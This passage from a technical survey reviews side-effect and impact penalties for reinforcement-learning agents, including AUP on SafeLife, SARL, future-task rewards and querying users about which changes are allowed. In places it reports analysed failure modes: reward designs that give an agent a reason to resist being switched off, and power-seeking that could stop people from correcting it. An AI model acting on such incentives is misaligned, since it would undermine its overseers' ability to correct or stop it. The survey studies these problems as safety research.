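| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

As a rule of thumb, disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the side-effect score, so PPO disturbed roughly one pattern per episode and the default AUP agent about half of one. Raising λ above 0.1 reduces side effects further, but mostly because the agent does less. Per point of reward, the side-effect score is 0.14 for PPO, 0.07 for AUP at λ = 0.1, 0.08 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 1. The best value tested, 0.1, was also the smallest, so an even smaller λ might have done as well or better.

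At the default settings, AUP had 52% of PPO's side effects in this comparison and 28% in the main one, although the task is the same. The two comparisons used different sets of generated levels, and Turner and colleagues report that AUP's results depend on which levels an agent gets. A gap this large makes the exact percentages in the first table less reliable than their general direction.

In both comparisons, agents were tested on the levels they had trained on. When every episode took place in a new level, the default AUP agent's side-effect score was 3.93, 22% lower than PPO's 5.04, but it earned 19% less reward. With a code of 16 numbers instead of one, AUP reduced side effects by the same 22% and earned as much reward as PPO. That 22% reduction is probably the fairest estimate of how well the method works outside its training levels, and it is much smaller than the reductions in the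 headline results.

Adding auxiliary rewards made AUP worse, the opposite of the gridworld result. The agent did slightly worse with two than with one. With four, reward fell from 30.9 to 9.6 and the side-effect score rose to 3.77, and with eight the agent received almost no reward. Turner and colleagues were surprised and offered no explanation. The design of the comparison may be part of the reason. If the code was still a single number, as their description implies, the additional auxiliary rewards were only copies or rescalings of the first, and would have added more networks that could be wrong but no new information about the world.

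Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary reward is enough because destroying patterns lowers attainable utility under most reward functions at once. AUP agents may instead be more hesitant near anything that changes the observed image. The experiments don't separate these explanations, because nobody knows what the encoder's output represents. Turner and colleagues call for better ways to interpret the learned Q-values.

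### A second agent as a brake

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, left the task reward alone and trained two agents. The safe agent learns only to avoid side effects, and the task agent learns the task. For any state, each agent gives a probability to every possible action. The task agent then minimises

$$L_{task} + \beta \cdot D(p_{task}, p_{safe})$$

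where $L_{task}$ is the usual PPO training loss, $D$ is a distance between the two sets of probabilities, and β is a weight that does the job of λ.

One of the two distances they tried is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Unlike Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be infinite, it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. For example, an agent might have only two actions, walking through a green pattern and walking round it. If the task agent walks through with probability 0.9 and the safe agent with probability 0.1, the distance is about 0.37. If the task agent also goes round with probability 0.9, the distance is zero. The penalty is therefore largest in states where the two agents disagree, and it disappears where they would act the same way.

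AUP builds its own training signal, but Miret and colleagues trained SARL's safe agent on the step-by-step impact penalty that SafeLife supplies. SARL therefore requires an existing measure of side effects and can only be as good as that measure. It is attractive because a designer can train the safe agent once and reuse it. Miret and colleagues trained safe agents on levels without spawners and then used them, with no further training, to restrain agents on different tasks, including levels with spawners.

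They tested the agents on 100 levels not used in training and compared them with an agent that had SafeLife's penalty subtracted from its reward. On three of the four tasks the results were close, and the reused safe agents did about as well as the penalised agent. On the fourth, removing red cells on levels with spawners, the penalised agent caused few side effects because it did little and never learned the task, while every SARL agent learned it.

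For the published comparison, Miret and colleagues kept the version of each agent that finished the test levels fastest, so they used the same levels for selection and evaluation. They chose the weights by judgement and tried only one value, 0.3, for the rival penalty. They also list no run of an agent without a safety measure, so the tests can't measure how much SARL reduces side effects. SARL has run in a large environment, but it stays at the first grade, "argued", because a remedy must beat the same agent without it to move up.

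### Charging only for the final state

Many penalties penalise an agent for disturbing something even if it puts it back. A robot that lifts a vase to dust the shelf could accumulate a large penalty although the room ends up just as it was. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proposes a distance-impact penalty that avoids this. The penalty at each step is γ times the agent's new distance from the baseline, minus its old distance, so repairing a disturbance cancels the earlier penalties.

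Suppose γ is 0.9, lifting the vase creates a distance of 1, and the robot holds it for one step before replacing it. The charges on the three steps are 0.9, −0.1 and −1. With discounting, they add up to 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0. If the robot never replaces the vase and the episode ends after three steps, the charges are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1. With discounting, these add up to 0.729, which is 0.9³ times the final distance.

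Griffin and colleagues prove that the total depends only on the agent's final impact. They also give conditions under which the optimal policy stays the same despite a misspecified reward, and they bound the error when it does not. In their experiments in several gridworlds, they found that the penalty can prevent side effects while still letting the agent finish its task.

The formula gives the final distance less weight the later the episode ends, so with γ at 0.97 a broken vase has about 5% of its full weight after 100 steps. If the task never ends and the distance has an upper limit, the penalty shrinks to zero and no longer affects which policy is best. A designer would need to fix an end to the task or make the distance grow with time. The penalty also ignores harm that somebody suffers before the agent repairs the damage. Griffin and colleagues describe it as scalable and compatible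 with standard deep reinforcement learning, but they tested it in gridworlds, so it reaches the third grade.

### What the tests leave out

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (2022), Schimpf and Fluri, two participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, tried to work out how such methods could help outside small simulated worlds. They examined relative reachability, AUP and the future-tasks method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020. They ran no experiments, but concluded that none of the methods was ready for the real world.

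One objection is that the agent has to learn its penalty before the penalty can have any effect. In SafeLife, AUP first acts for 1.1 million steps without a penalty. Nothing prevents damage if these steps take place in the real world, and values learned in a simulator may be wrong for the real world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP can make serious mistakes during training. Schimpf and Fluri want mathematical guarantees before an agent first acts in the real world. They concede that nearly all machine learning lacks such guarantees, but argue that there may be no second attempt with a very capable system.

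Errors in the learned values matter after training too. In SafeLife, AUP agents with longer codes usually had more side effects, and Turner and colleagues found that the longer codes produced auxiliary rewards that were harder to learn. A wrong Q-value can cause the penalty to miss damage or to apply to a harmless action.

Schimpf and Fluri also object that the methods assume the agent sees the whole state of its world, which no robot does. Forecasts of what would happen if the agent did nothing become less accurate with every step, and in a chaotic system such as the weather they soon become useless. This is a serious problem for penalties that simulate inaction from the start of a task, but it matters less for AUP in SafeLife, which makes no forecast. Schimpf and Fluri accept that AUP might work wherever an agent can learn a value function, even if it can't see everything. Turner and colleagues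 had not tested it in such a setting, and noted that the auxiliary values might miss effects far from the agent.

Other agents can disturb the baseline. Schimpf and Fluri imagine an AI that compares the world with one in which it had done nothing, and in which a rival AI would have destroyed most of what exists. The future-tasks method then has almost nothing to protect, so the first AI is free to pursue its flawed reward. The same applies to relative reachability with this baseline, because it doesn't penalise an agent for losing access to states that are already unreachable in the baseline. A stepwise baseline is much less vulnerable, since the rival would have to do the damage within a single step. SafeLife has spawners but no other agents, so its results don't test this problem.

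Schimpf and Fluri's last objection is that impact penalties don't distinguish good large effects from bad ones. They want an aligned AI to be able to stop a dangerous one, by drastic means if necessary. Whether this counts against AUP depends on what the AI is for. Turner wants the penalty to prevent an AI from taking such power, because its designers may be wrong about its goals. A commenter asked whether Schimpf and Fluri pictured the penalty as a strict starting point that the agent could unlearn over time. The reply was that starting strict seemed sensible and people could also approve high-impact actions, provided they understood the consequences.

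### After SafeLife

Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) also used SafeLife in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, where they studied how common performance metrics relate to safety in a range of PPO and DQN agents. The same year, Lindner and colleagues wrote that the early results of impact regularisers were promising for some kinds of side effect, but that important challenges remained.

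Turner and colleagues hoped AUP would help with robots that learn in simulation before they work in the real world, but all the tests above took place on grids, without a physical robot. They left some of SafeLife's harder tasks for later, including one in which the agent must walk through either fragile green patterns or yellow ones that grow back. Later work on impact penalties has also looked at agents that run on language models.

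The two researchers most closely associated with these penalties valued them for different reasons. Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that many imagined catastrophes are side effects. A machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, for example, destroys everything else as a by-product of its goal. She described research on side effects as pursuing "minimalistic value alignment". Turner's hopes, as the last section explained, had narrowed to keeping robots from breaking things. The SafeLife results are more relevant to Turner's goal than to the catastrophes Krakovna described, since the worst an agent can do in SafeLife is ruin some green cells. Turner and colleagues also warned that developers might cut corners on safety wherever the penalty lowers performance, as it did on append-still.

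On the scale of evidence, AUP with a learned auxiliary reward is at the fourth grade, tested in large environments or benchmarks.

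## Rewarding the ability to carry out future tasks

Relative reachability and AUP both measure impact by what the agent can still do, but their definitions give no reason for a designer to care about that. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) called the earlier penalties "somewhat ad-hoc" and started from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do another task in the same environment. For example, a robot that breaks a vase during its first task can't later put flowers in it.

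They therefore pay the agent a bonus for how well it could still do a task that nobody has set yet. The future task starts from wherever the current one ends, and nobody tidies up in between. Each possible future task $i$ consists of reaching one particular state, which earns 1 point. The agent's prospects on that task from state $s$ are simply the reachability of the goal state, as in relative reachability:

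$$V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Here $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps on the best route. The bonus is a weighted average over tasks:

$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, which Krakovna and colleagues set equal for all states, and β is the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. The factor 1 − γ comes from treating the discount factor γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step.

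In the earlier room with two vases and 32 states, a patient robot that spares both vases collects a bonus of almost β when it finishes. If it has broken one vase, it can reach only 16 states and collects about β/2. Krakovna and colleagues expect a bonus based on such simple tasks to also protect the ability to do more complicated ones, since a robot that has spared two vases can also do a job that needs both. The older remedy of rewarding an agent for staying able to return to its starting state is the special case in which that return is the only possible future task.

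### Why the agent needs a reference

On its own, the bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a world with only two states, which can be pictured as a dish of food on the table and the same dish eaten. By default a customer eats the food, but the agent can hold on to the dish indefinitely. Both states are reachable while the food is there, but only the eaten state is reachable afterwards. If the two future tasks are equally likely, γ is 0.9 and β is 1, letting the customer eat earns a total bonus of 0.45 after the first step, while holding on to the dish earns 0.855. The agent has an incentive to keep the food unless the "eaten" task is at least ten times as likely as the other.

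Their solution is an imaginary reference agent. It starts where the real agent started and follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, for the same number of steps. The algorithm then draws a future task and sends both agents towards its goal. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the task pays only when both are there:

$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

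Here $s'$ is the reference agent's state. In the example, the reference agent has let the customer eat, so it can never reach the state with the food, and that task now gives no reward whatever the real agent does. The other task gives its reward immediately if the customer has eaten, and a step later if the agent is still holding the dish. The totals become 0.45 for letting the customer eat and 0.405 for holding the dish.

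Krakovna and colleagues prove that, with this bonus, an agent with no other task has no reason to depart from the baseline policy in any deterministic world, meaning one without chance events. The larger of the two step counts can't be smaller than the reference agent's own count, so no policy earns a bigger bonus than the baseline policy.

In such worlds the reward is also equivalent to relative reachability with a baseline of inaction since the start. If the two agents are $n$ and $n'$ steps from a state, the new reward is the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$, while the relative reachability penalty is $\gamma^{n'}$ minus that same number. The agent has no influence on $n'$, so both rules rank its policies the same way. Naiff and Goel rewrite the reward as a penalty, which makes it clearer that it gives less weight to states that were already far away. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the penalty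 for a two-step delay is 0.171 for a state that was one step away, but only 0.023 for one that was 20 steps away.

The proof fails once chance is involved. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent in a room with a vase, and a person who walks in and knocks the vase over 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the others. But the formula treats chance events in the real world and the reference world as independent. If the agent stands aside, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it guards the vase, that probability rises to 0.9, so it has an incentive to interfere with the person.

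The comparison should use the same chance events in both worlds, so that, without interference, the person knocks the vase over in both or in neither. A programmer can arrange this in a simulator by fixing the random seed. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it anywhere else, so a household robot lacks the guarantee.

### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward on the sushi and box levels, a level with a vase on the shortest path, and two new levels based on the puzzle game Sokoban. In the new levels, the agent collects coins and can push the boxes in its way into places from which they can't be recovered. Since a coin disappears when the agent takes it, the task itself is irreversible. The table gives the average number of interferences (sushi) or side effects (all other levels) per episode. "Exact" agents learned the values for each goal state separately,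 and "network" agents estimated them with a small neural network that takes a starting state and a goal state as inputs.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 boxes, 2 coins | 3 boxes, 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Way back to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with reference, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
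| Future tasks, no reference, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with reference, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for keeping a way back to the start fails on the box and coin levels for the same reason unreachability did: the agent loses the whole bonus just by doing the task. The future-task agent can still lose reward by causing side effects, so it avoids them on the boxes. The reference agent changes the result only on the sushi level, because nothing in the other levels moves unless the agent moves it. The experimental evidence for the reference agent therefore comes from one small level.

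The network agent is less reliable, and its errors grow with the size of the puzzle. It prevents 88% of side effects on the vase level but only 65% on the largest, where it is still useful because the exact method can't run.

Krakovna and colleagues chose β by a better method than the earlier comparison of penalties, which had picked λ using the hidden score. They tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest that still let the agent earn its full task reward (at least 90% of it for the network agents). A designer could follow this rule without knowing the true reward. However, the values are about three times apart, so the rule could still miss a narrow safe range.

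### The open front door

The reference agent does nothing from the start of the episode, whereas AUP compares each action with doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues defend their choice with an example. An agent must open the front door of a house to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

With the stepwise baseline and an inaction rollout, the agent incurs a penalty for opening the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. Closing the door afterwards does not remove that penalty. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent incurs no further penalty for leaving the door open. AUP could even penalise closing the door, because it penalises gains in ability and the agent can do more with a whole vase than with a broken one. If the baseline is inaction since the start,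 the door never opens and the vase stays whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

Closing the door is desirable offsetting. The same baseline also produces undesirable offsetting in the conveyor-belt level, where the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the effect being undone is part of the task. Rescuing the vase is the point of the task, but opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop.

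They suggest leaving this distinction to the task reward. The designer rewards every state in which the vase is intact, rather than rewarding the agent once for taking it off the belt, so putting it back on the belt loses reward. They concede that a task reward can't list everything the agent should leave alone, but think it can reasonably cover what the task is meant to achieve.

Lindner and colleagues object that a finished state can have bad side effects. Suppose an agent must light a fire in the grate and earns a point for every step on which the fire burns. A reward large enough to stop it from putting the fire out may also be large enough to make it ignore the smoke filling the room. Some tasks also have no finished state, because the agent earns its reward gradually. An agent that is rewarded for as long as the task stays done also has a reason to resist being switched off, since that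 would end the reward. This last problem is serious because it recreates the behaviour that AUP's penalty on gains was meant to prevent.

Their own suggestion uses a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. If a task has a goal state, the task's consequences are the nodes that the goal's arrows point to. The baseline should stop the agent from interfering with those nodes and let it offset anything else. The vase survives because the agent takes it off the belt, so the agent must not undo that effect. The vase in the hall breaks because the door is open, not because the agent reaches the shop, so the agent may prevent the breakage.

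Lindner and colleagues don't test the idea, and they leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem. Somebody would also have to supply the graph. The rule, as they state it, stops the agent from undoing the goal's bad consequences as well as its good ones. For example, if the goal is a lit fire, the agent would not be allowed to open a window to let out the smoke, because the smoke follows from the fire.

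Naiff and Goel point out that undoing a recent, temporary change is usually harmless, but reversing something done long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. They suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a fixed window and compares its plan with doing nothing for that long. It would then close the door, but would not dismantle a bridge it built last year. The agent might still put the vase back on the belt within the window, and it would miss damage that appears later.

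### When the true reward arrives late

The future-task reward assumes that the agent will get a different task later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, instead assume that the agent has one true reward function throughout and learns it late. They describe this as an assistance game, in which a human and an AI assistant both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At some random time the human reveals the true one, and from then on the assistant follows the best policy for it. One of their examples is a restaurant before opening time, where the staff don't know what the first customer will order and should prepare for a range of dishes.

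The remaining question is how the assistant should behave while it waits. Turner and colleagues prove that the value of any waiting policy is the reward the assistant collects before the correction plus its power at the moment of correction, which they define as the return it could then achieve. Both terms are averages over all the reward functions the assistant considers possible. The best policy balances the two.

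If the human has a fixed chance $p$ of revealing the reward on every step, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. This matters for computation, because problems with hidden information are very hard to solve in general and ordinary decision processes are not. The future-task reward is approximately the special case in which every possible reward function pays for a single state. If a designer knows only that the correction should take about 100 steps on average, Turner and colleagues recommend setting $p$ to 1/100, which assumes the least beyond that average.

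Rearranging the reward into the form of an impact penalty gives a penalty weight of λ = p/(1 − p), the odds of a correction on any given step. If the human is likely to correct the agent within a couple of steps ($p$ = 0.5), λ is 1, and if the correction takes 100 steps, λ is about 0.01. The formula therefore implies that an agent becomes less conservative when it expects a later correction, although Turner and colleagues write the opposite, that λ grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. Their main theorem also contradicts that claim, because under it an assistant that expects no correction can't do better than maximise average reward. Less caution makes sense for an agent that discounts the future, but it means that the agent is least cautious when its designers are slowest to notice mistakes.

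The theory does not justify a baseline either. Turner and colleagues include one in their penalty, but it depends only on the time step and not on what the agent does, so removing it does not change the best policy. The assistant in this game is better off with more options, and it would take the sushi off the belt if sushi might be needed under any of its possible reward functions. The game therefore gives the assistant a reason to preserve options, but not to avoid interfering with other people.

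Several other assumptions make the game easier than real life. The human reveals the whole reward function at once, and the timing doesn't depend on anything the agent does. In practice, Turner and colleagues warn, seeking power may be a bad idea in a world shared with people, because the agent might stop them from correcting it. The agent also needs a sensible distribution over reward functions, which they admit is hard to write down. They had not shown that AUP, or any other existing method, solves the game.

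They used the game to evaluate AUP on two gridworlds, Options and Damage. They let an ordinary agent and an AUP agent each act for ten steps, then revealed a reward function and calculated how well each agent could do from there. They repeated this with 1,000 random reward functions.

- In Options, where the ordinary agent pushes a crate into a corner, AUP scored higher on 78% of the functions, by 15.59 on average.
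- In Damage, where the ordinary agent walks into a person, AUP scored higher on only 49%. The average gain was 1.22 and the median was −0.03.

When the revealed function was the one the levels were built around (reach the goal, avoid the side effect), AUP was ahead by 472 and 495. When it was the exact opposite, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20, so it had kept its ability to do almost anything. Turner and colleagues also tested a penalty without the absolute value, which, as they print the formula, rewards the agent for losing abilities. The agent behaved exactly as before, so AUP's good results on these two levels don't show whether preserving abilities was what mattered.

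Turner and colleagues were unsure why Damage differed from Options. Whatever the reason, an agent that had walked into somebody could earn about as much under a typical random reward function as one that hadn't. The score measured only what the agent could do, so it left out the harm to the other person.

### Other people's prospects

Future-task rewards and AUP protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also observes in contrasting them with safeguards against harm to a recipient. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's prospects with those of whoever acts after it. The agent has a set of value functions $V$, each with a probability. They may describe several people, or several guesses about one person, or even a passive process such as a waterway. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, its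 last reward is

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is its ordinary reward. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and everyone else's prospects count. Without discounting, the basic future-task reward is a special case in which the value functions all belong to the agent.

They tested this in a gridworld modelled on the game Minecraft, where agents collect wood and a hammer and build a box in a factory that has only one key. When $\alpha_2$ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the next one can't get in. With a small positive $\alpha_2$, the first agent returns the key on its way out, and with a larger one it also carries extra materials to the factory for its successor. The two agents' combined reward is highest at an intermediate value of $\alpha_2$.

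In another version, both agents act at the same time, and the second follows a fixed routine. At every step, the first agent receives a share of the second's expected reward.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | keeps the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | waits and lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

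The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. By waiting, the first agent loses 8 points and saves the second 8, so waiting is worthwhile only if the weight exceeds 1. A very small concern for others prevents nearly all the damage here, but the gain is this large because the designers gave a large penalty to an agent that can't finish its task.

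A designer can also give different people different weights. In one example, three agents walk to an exit and lose 1 point per step. The second agent has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever somebody crosses it. The acting agent crosses the garden if the owner's weight is 0 and walks around it if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because the 20 points this saves the owner count as 200 in the acting agent's reward. The fence also forces the third agent to take the longer route and lose points for the extra steps.

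The result also depends on the rule for combining the other agents' prospects. In another example, several agents will each want to play with a doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. If it maximises the average, it puts the doll near most of them. If it maximises the worst case, it reduces the distance for whoever is furthest away. A third rule, the closest to an ordinary impact penalty, penalises the agent for making anyone worse off than at the start and gives no credit for making them better off. The agent then leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of them worse off.

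Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has made things worse for others can put off the final penalty by never finishing. If the penalty is 10 and γ is 0.9, ten unpenalised steps of idling reduce it to about 3.5 after discounting. They prove that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step is penalised and finishing is always possible. They also acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, so the designer has to choose weights that make them comparable. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* avoids part of this scaling problem by first limiting harm to the recipient and then choosing only among the remaining options.

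The larger difficulty is obtaining the value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but try none of these. Accurate value functions would remove the need for a reference agent in the sushi problem, because taking the dish would lower the customer's expected return. If the value functions are wrong, however, the agent could be rewarded for harming people as if it had helped them.

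### Judging other people's prospects without knowing their goals

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, try to do without other people's rewards. Their agent learns Q-values for a set of random reward functions, as in AUP. It then uses the same Q-values in two ways. It subtracts a penalty for any action that lowers its own values compared with doing nothing. It also adds an empathy term, which is the average change in value from the other person's position, written $o$:

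$$\text{Empathy}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\,Q_i(o,a) - Q_i(o,\varnothing)\,\big]$$

The test is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In a small grid, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats next to it, but its reward has no term for the vats or the person who may be inside one. An agent that enters a vat stays trapped until the episode ends, so it learns that being in a vat is worth little and applies that estimate to the person. The table shows three of the six levels, with averages over the last 100 training episodes.

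| Level | Measure | Task reward only | With penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trapped | vats left whole | 4% | 99.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Person trapped, rescue needs a detour | people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Person trapped, other vats nearby | people rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The agent with only the penalty leaves the person in the vat, which is the clearest example so far of how a pure impact penalty fails when the starting state is already bad. The empathy term alone works nearly as well as the full method wherever somebody is trapped, so the penalty is useful mainly when nobody is. Even then it doesn't always work. On another level with nobody trapped, a third of the vats ended up broken, compared with half without the penalty, although the paper describes the agent as going round them.

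The method assumes that what is bad for the agent is bad for the other person. That holds in these levels because the designers made the vats trap the agent too. A waterproof robot would not learn from its own experience that deep water is dangerous to a child. Tong and colleagues argue that the agent and the person share an environment, so similar outcomes follow for both, and that random rewards avoid wrongly assuming they also share a task. But random rewards measure roughly how many options a person has, not what the person wants. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues similarly rewarded an assistant for increasing a human's empowerment. According to Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, this sometimes worked better than inferring the human's goal.

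Tong and colleagues say that their environment is still too simple. The future-task reward and the two rewards based on other people's prospects are all at the third grade on the scale of evidence, meaning they have been tested in gridworlds.

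## Learning from people which changes are acceptable

An impact penalty that treats all changes alike can steer an agent towards the harmful ones. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, the penalty depends only on the mass of the waste. Suppose two reactions each give output worth 10, but one releases 1 tonne of poison and the other 5 tonnes of oxygen. If the penalty is λ per tonne, the agent's reward is 10 − λ for the reaction that releases poison and 10 − 5λ for the one that releases oxygen, so no positive λ makes it choose the oxygen.

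The penalty has no separate weight for each kind of waste. If a tonne of poison counted as 20 and a tonne of oxygen as 0, the agent would choose the oxygen at any positive λ. Attainable utility preservation allows such weights, because a designer can pick auxiliary value functions that reflect which side effects matter. But Lindner and colleagues point out that these functions would have to be correct in all states, so the designer could misspecify them just like the original reward.

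They suggest that the agent could instead ask the designer when the penalty is high, much as deployed software agents ask for confirmation before a risky step. However, this check is only as reliable as the penalty. In the plant, an agent that asked before releasing more than 2 tonnes would ask about the oxygen but release the poison without asking.

### Choosing what to ask

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) avoids this problem by letting the agent make only changes it knows are acceptable. The paper describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent may change features it knows to be free, but never those it knows to be locked, and it treats all others as locked until the user says otherwise. This rule prevents the side effects, and asking the user questions only helps the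 agent find a faster route that obeys it.

In their example, an agent has to turn off a switch in an office. The quickest route crosses a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and sometimes moving a box. To find out which features are worth asking about, the agent first plans as if it could change anything, and notes that it would cross the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, notes the door and the box, and continues until no new features turn up. Another box and another door never appear in any plan, so the agent has no reason to ask about them.

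The agent may still have more questions than the user is willing to answer. Suppose it can ask about only one feature. Its safe route takes 20 steps, but crossing the carpet would cut this to 10, opening the door to 14 and moving the box to 17. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user says no but would have agreed to the door, so the agent takes 6 more steps than if it had asked about the door. If it asks about the door or the box, the worst case is that the user says no but would have agreed to the carpet, which adds 10 steps. The agent therefore asks about the carpet, following the minimax-regret rule of choosing the question with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best question it could have asked. The agent does not need to estimate how likely the user is to say yes.

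Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random places and a carpet-free route along two edges. Over 1,500 layouts, their algorithm matched an exhaustive search in every case and took much less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when it could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When it could ask about nearly all of them, almost any choice of carpets did well. They scored the methods by worst-case regret, which a program can calculate from the layout, so no user answered any questions.

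A user may permit a change only on a condition, such as letting the agent open a door if it closes it by the end, as in the front-door example from the last section. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for such conditions, a simpler greedy method used both of its questions on the door, asking whether the agent could open it and whether it could stay open. Their algorithm asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one step.

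### When no safe route is known

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops the assumption of a guaranteed safe route. The agent asks one question at a time until it finds a safe route or can prove that none exists, in which case it reports that it cannot reach the goal safely. It starts with an estimate of the probability that each feature is free to change, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

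We can picture one of their examples as a choice between two routes. Both require moving a box, which the user allows with probability 0.5. One route also crosses a carpet and the other opens a door, and the user allows each of these with probability 0.6. Asking about the box first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both routes at once. Asking first about the carpet or the door, which are likelier to get a yes, takes 2.24. The algorithm scores each feature by how much a yes would help to open up a route and how much a no would help to rule routes out, weighted by the probability of each answer.

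On 6 × 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, the agent asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, while Zhang and colleagues' method needed far less computation. On a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, their method again needed fewer questions than most of the simpler methods.

Both methods assume that somebody has given the agent the right features and that the user understands them. If the agent's model has no feature for the carpet, the agent will walk across it without asking, since nothing in its model changes. Wrong answers are also a problem, especially when the user allows a harmful change, because the agent can then do the damage freely and has no reason to ask again. Wrongly forbidding a change only makes the route longer.

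The rule is also strict about small harms. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that an agent that stops whenever it cannot avoid some damage is unsuitable when people want the task done with as little damage as possible.

### Reading preferences off the room

Shah and colleagues use the state of the environment to infer preferences that the reward leaves out. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy path is evidence that people have been walking around it to avoid breaking it.

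Their algorithm is based on maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. The maximum causal entropy version assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones, and that an action becomes exponentially less likely the worse it is. The robot has not watched anyone, and sees only the state that past behaviour has left behind. For the vase, the reasoning goes like this:

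1. The robot considers possible reward functions for the person, such as one that penalises a broken vase and one that ignores it.
2. For each reward function, it predicts how the person would have moved around the room before it arrived.
3. It uses a model of the room to work out how likely the vase would be to have survived that behaviour.
4. It favours the reward functions that make the present room likely, and takes them into account when it plans its own task.

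As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the person has crossed the room three times. Someone who ignores the vase takes the short route through it on 75% of crossings, and someone who cares about it walks into it by accident on 1%. The vase survives all three crossings with probability 0.25³, or about 0.016, if the person ignores it and 0.99³, or about 0.97, if the person cares. An intact vase is therefore about 62 times as likely if the person cares. If the robot thought the two kinds of person equally likely before it saw the room, it is now about 98% sure that the person cares.

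If the carpet on the same path is worn, the calculation suggests that the owner does not mind people walking on it. An ordinary impact penalty can't make this distinction and would protect the carpet as well as the vase. The method can also show how people like things arranged, since books are unlikely to end up in alphabetical order by chance. Shah and colleagues report that their algorithm inferred both kinds of preference, but they tested it in proof-of-concept environments designed to show its properties.

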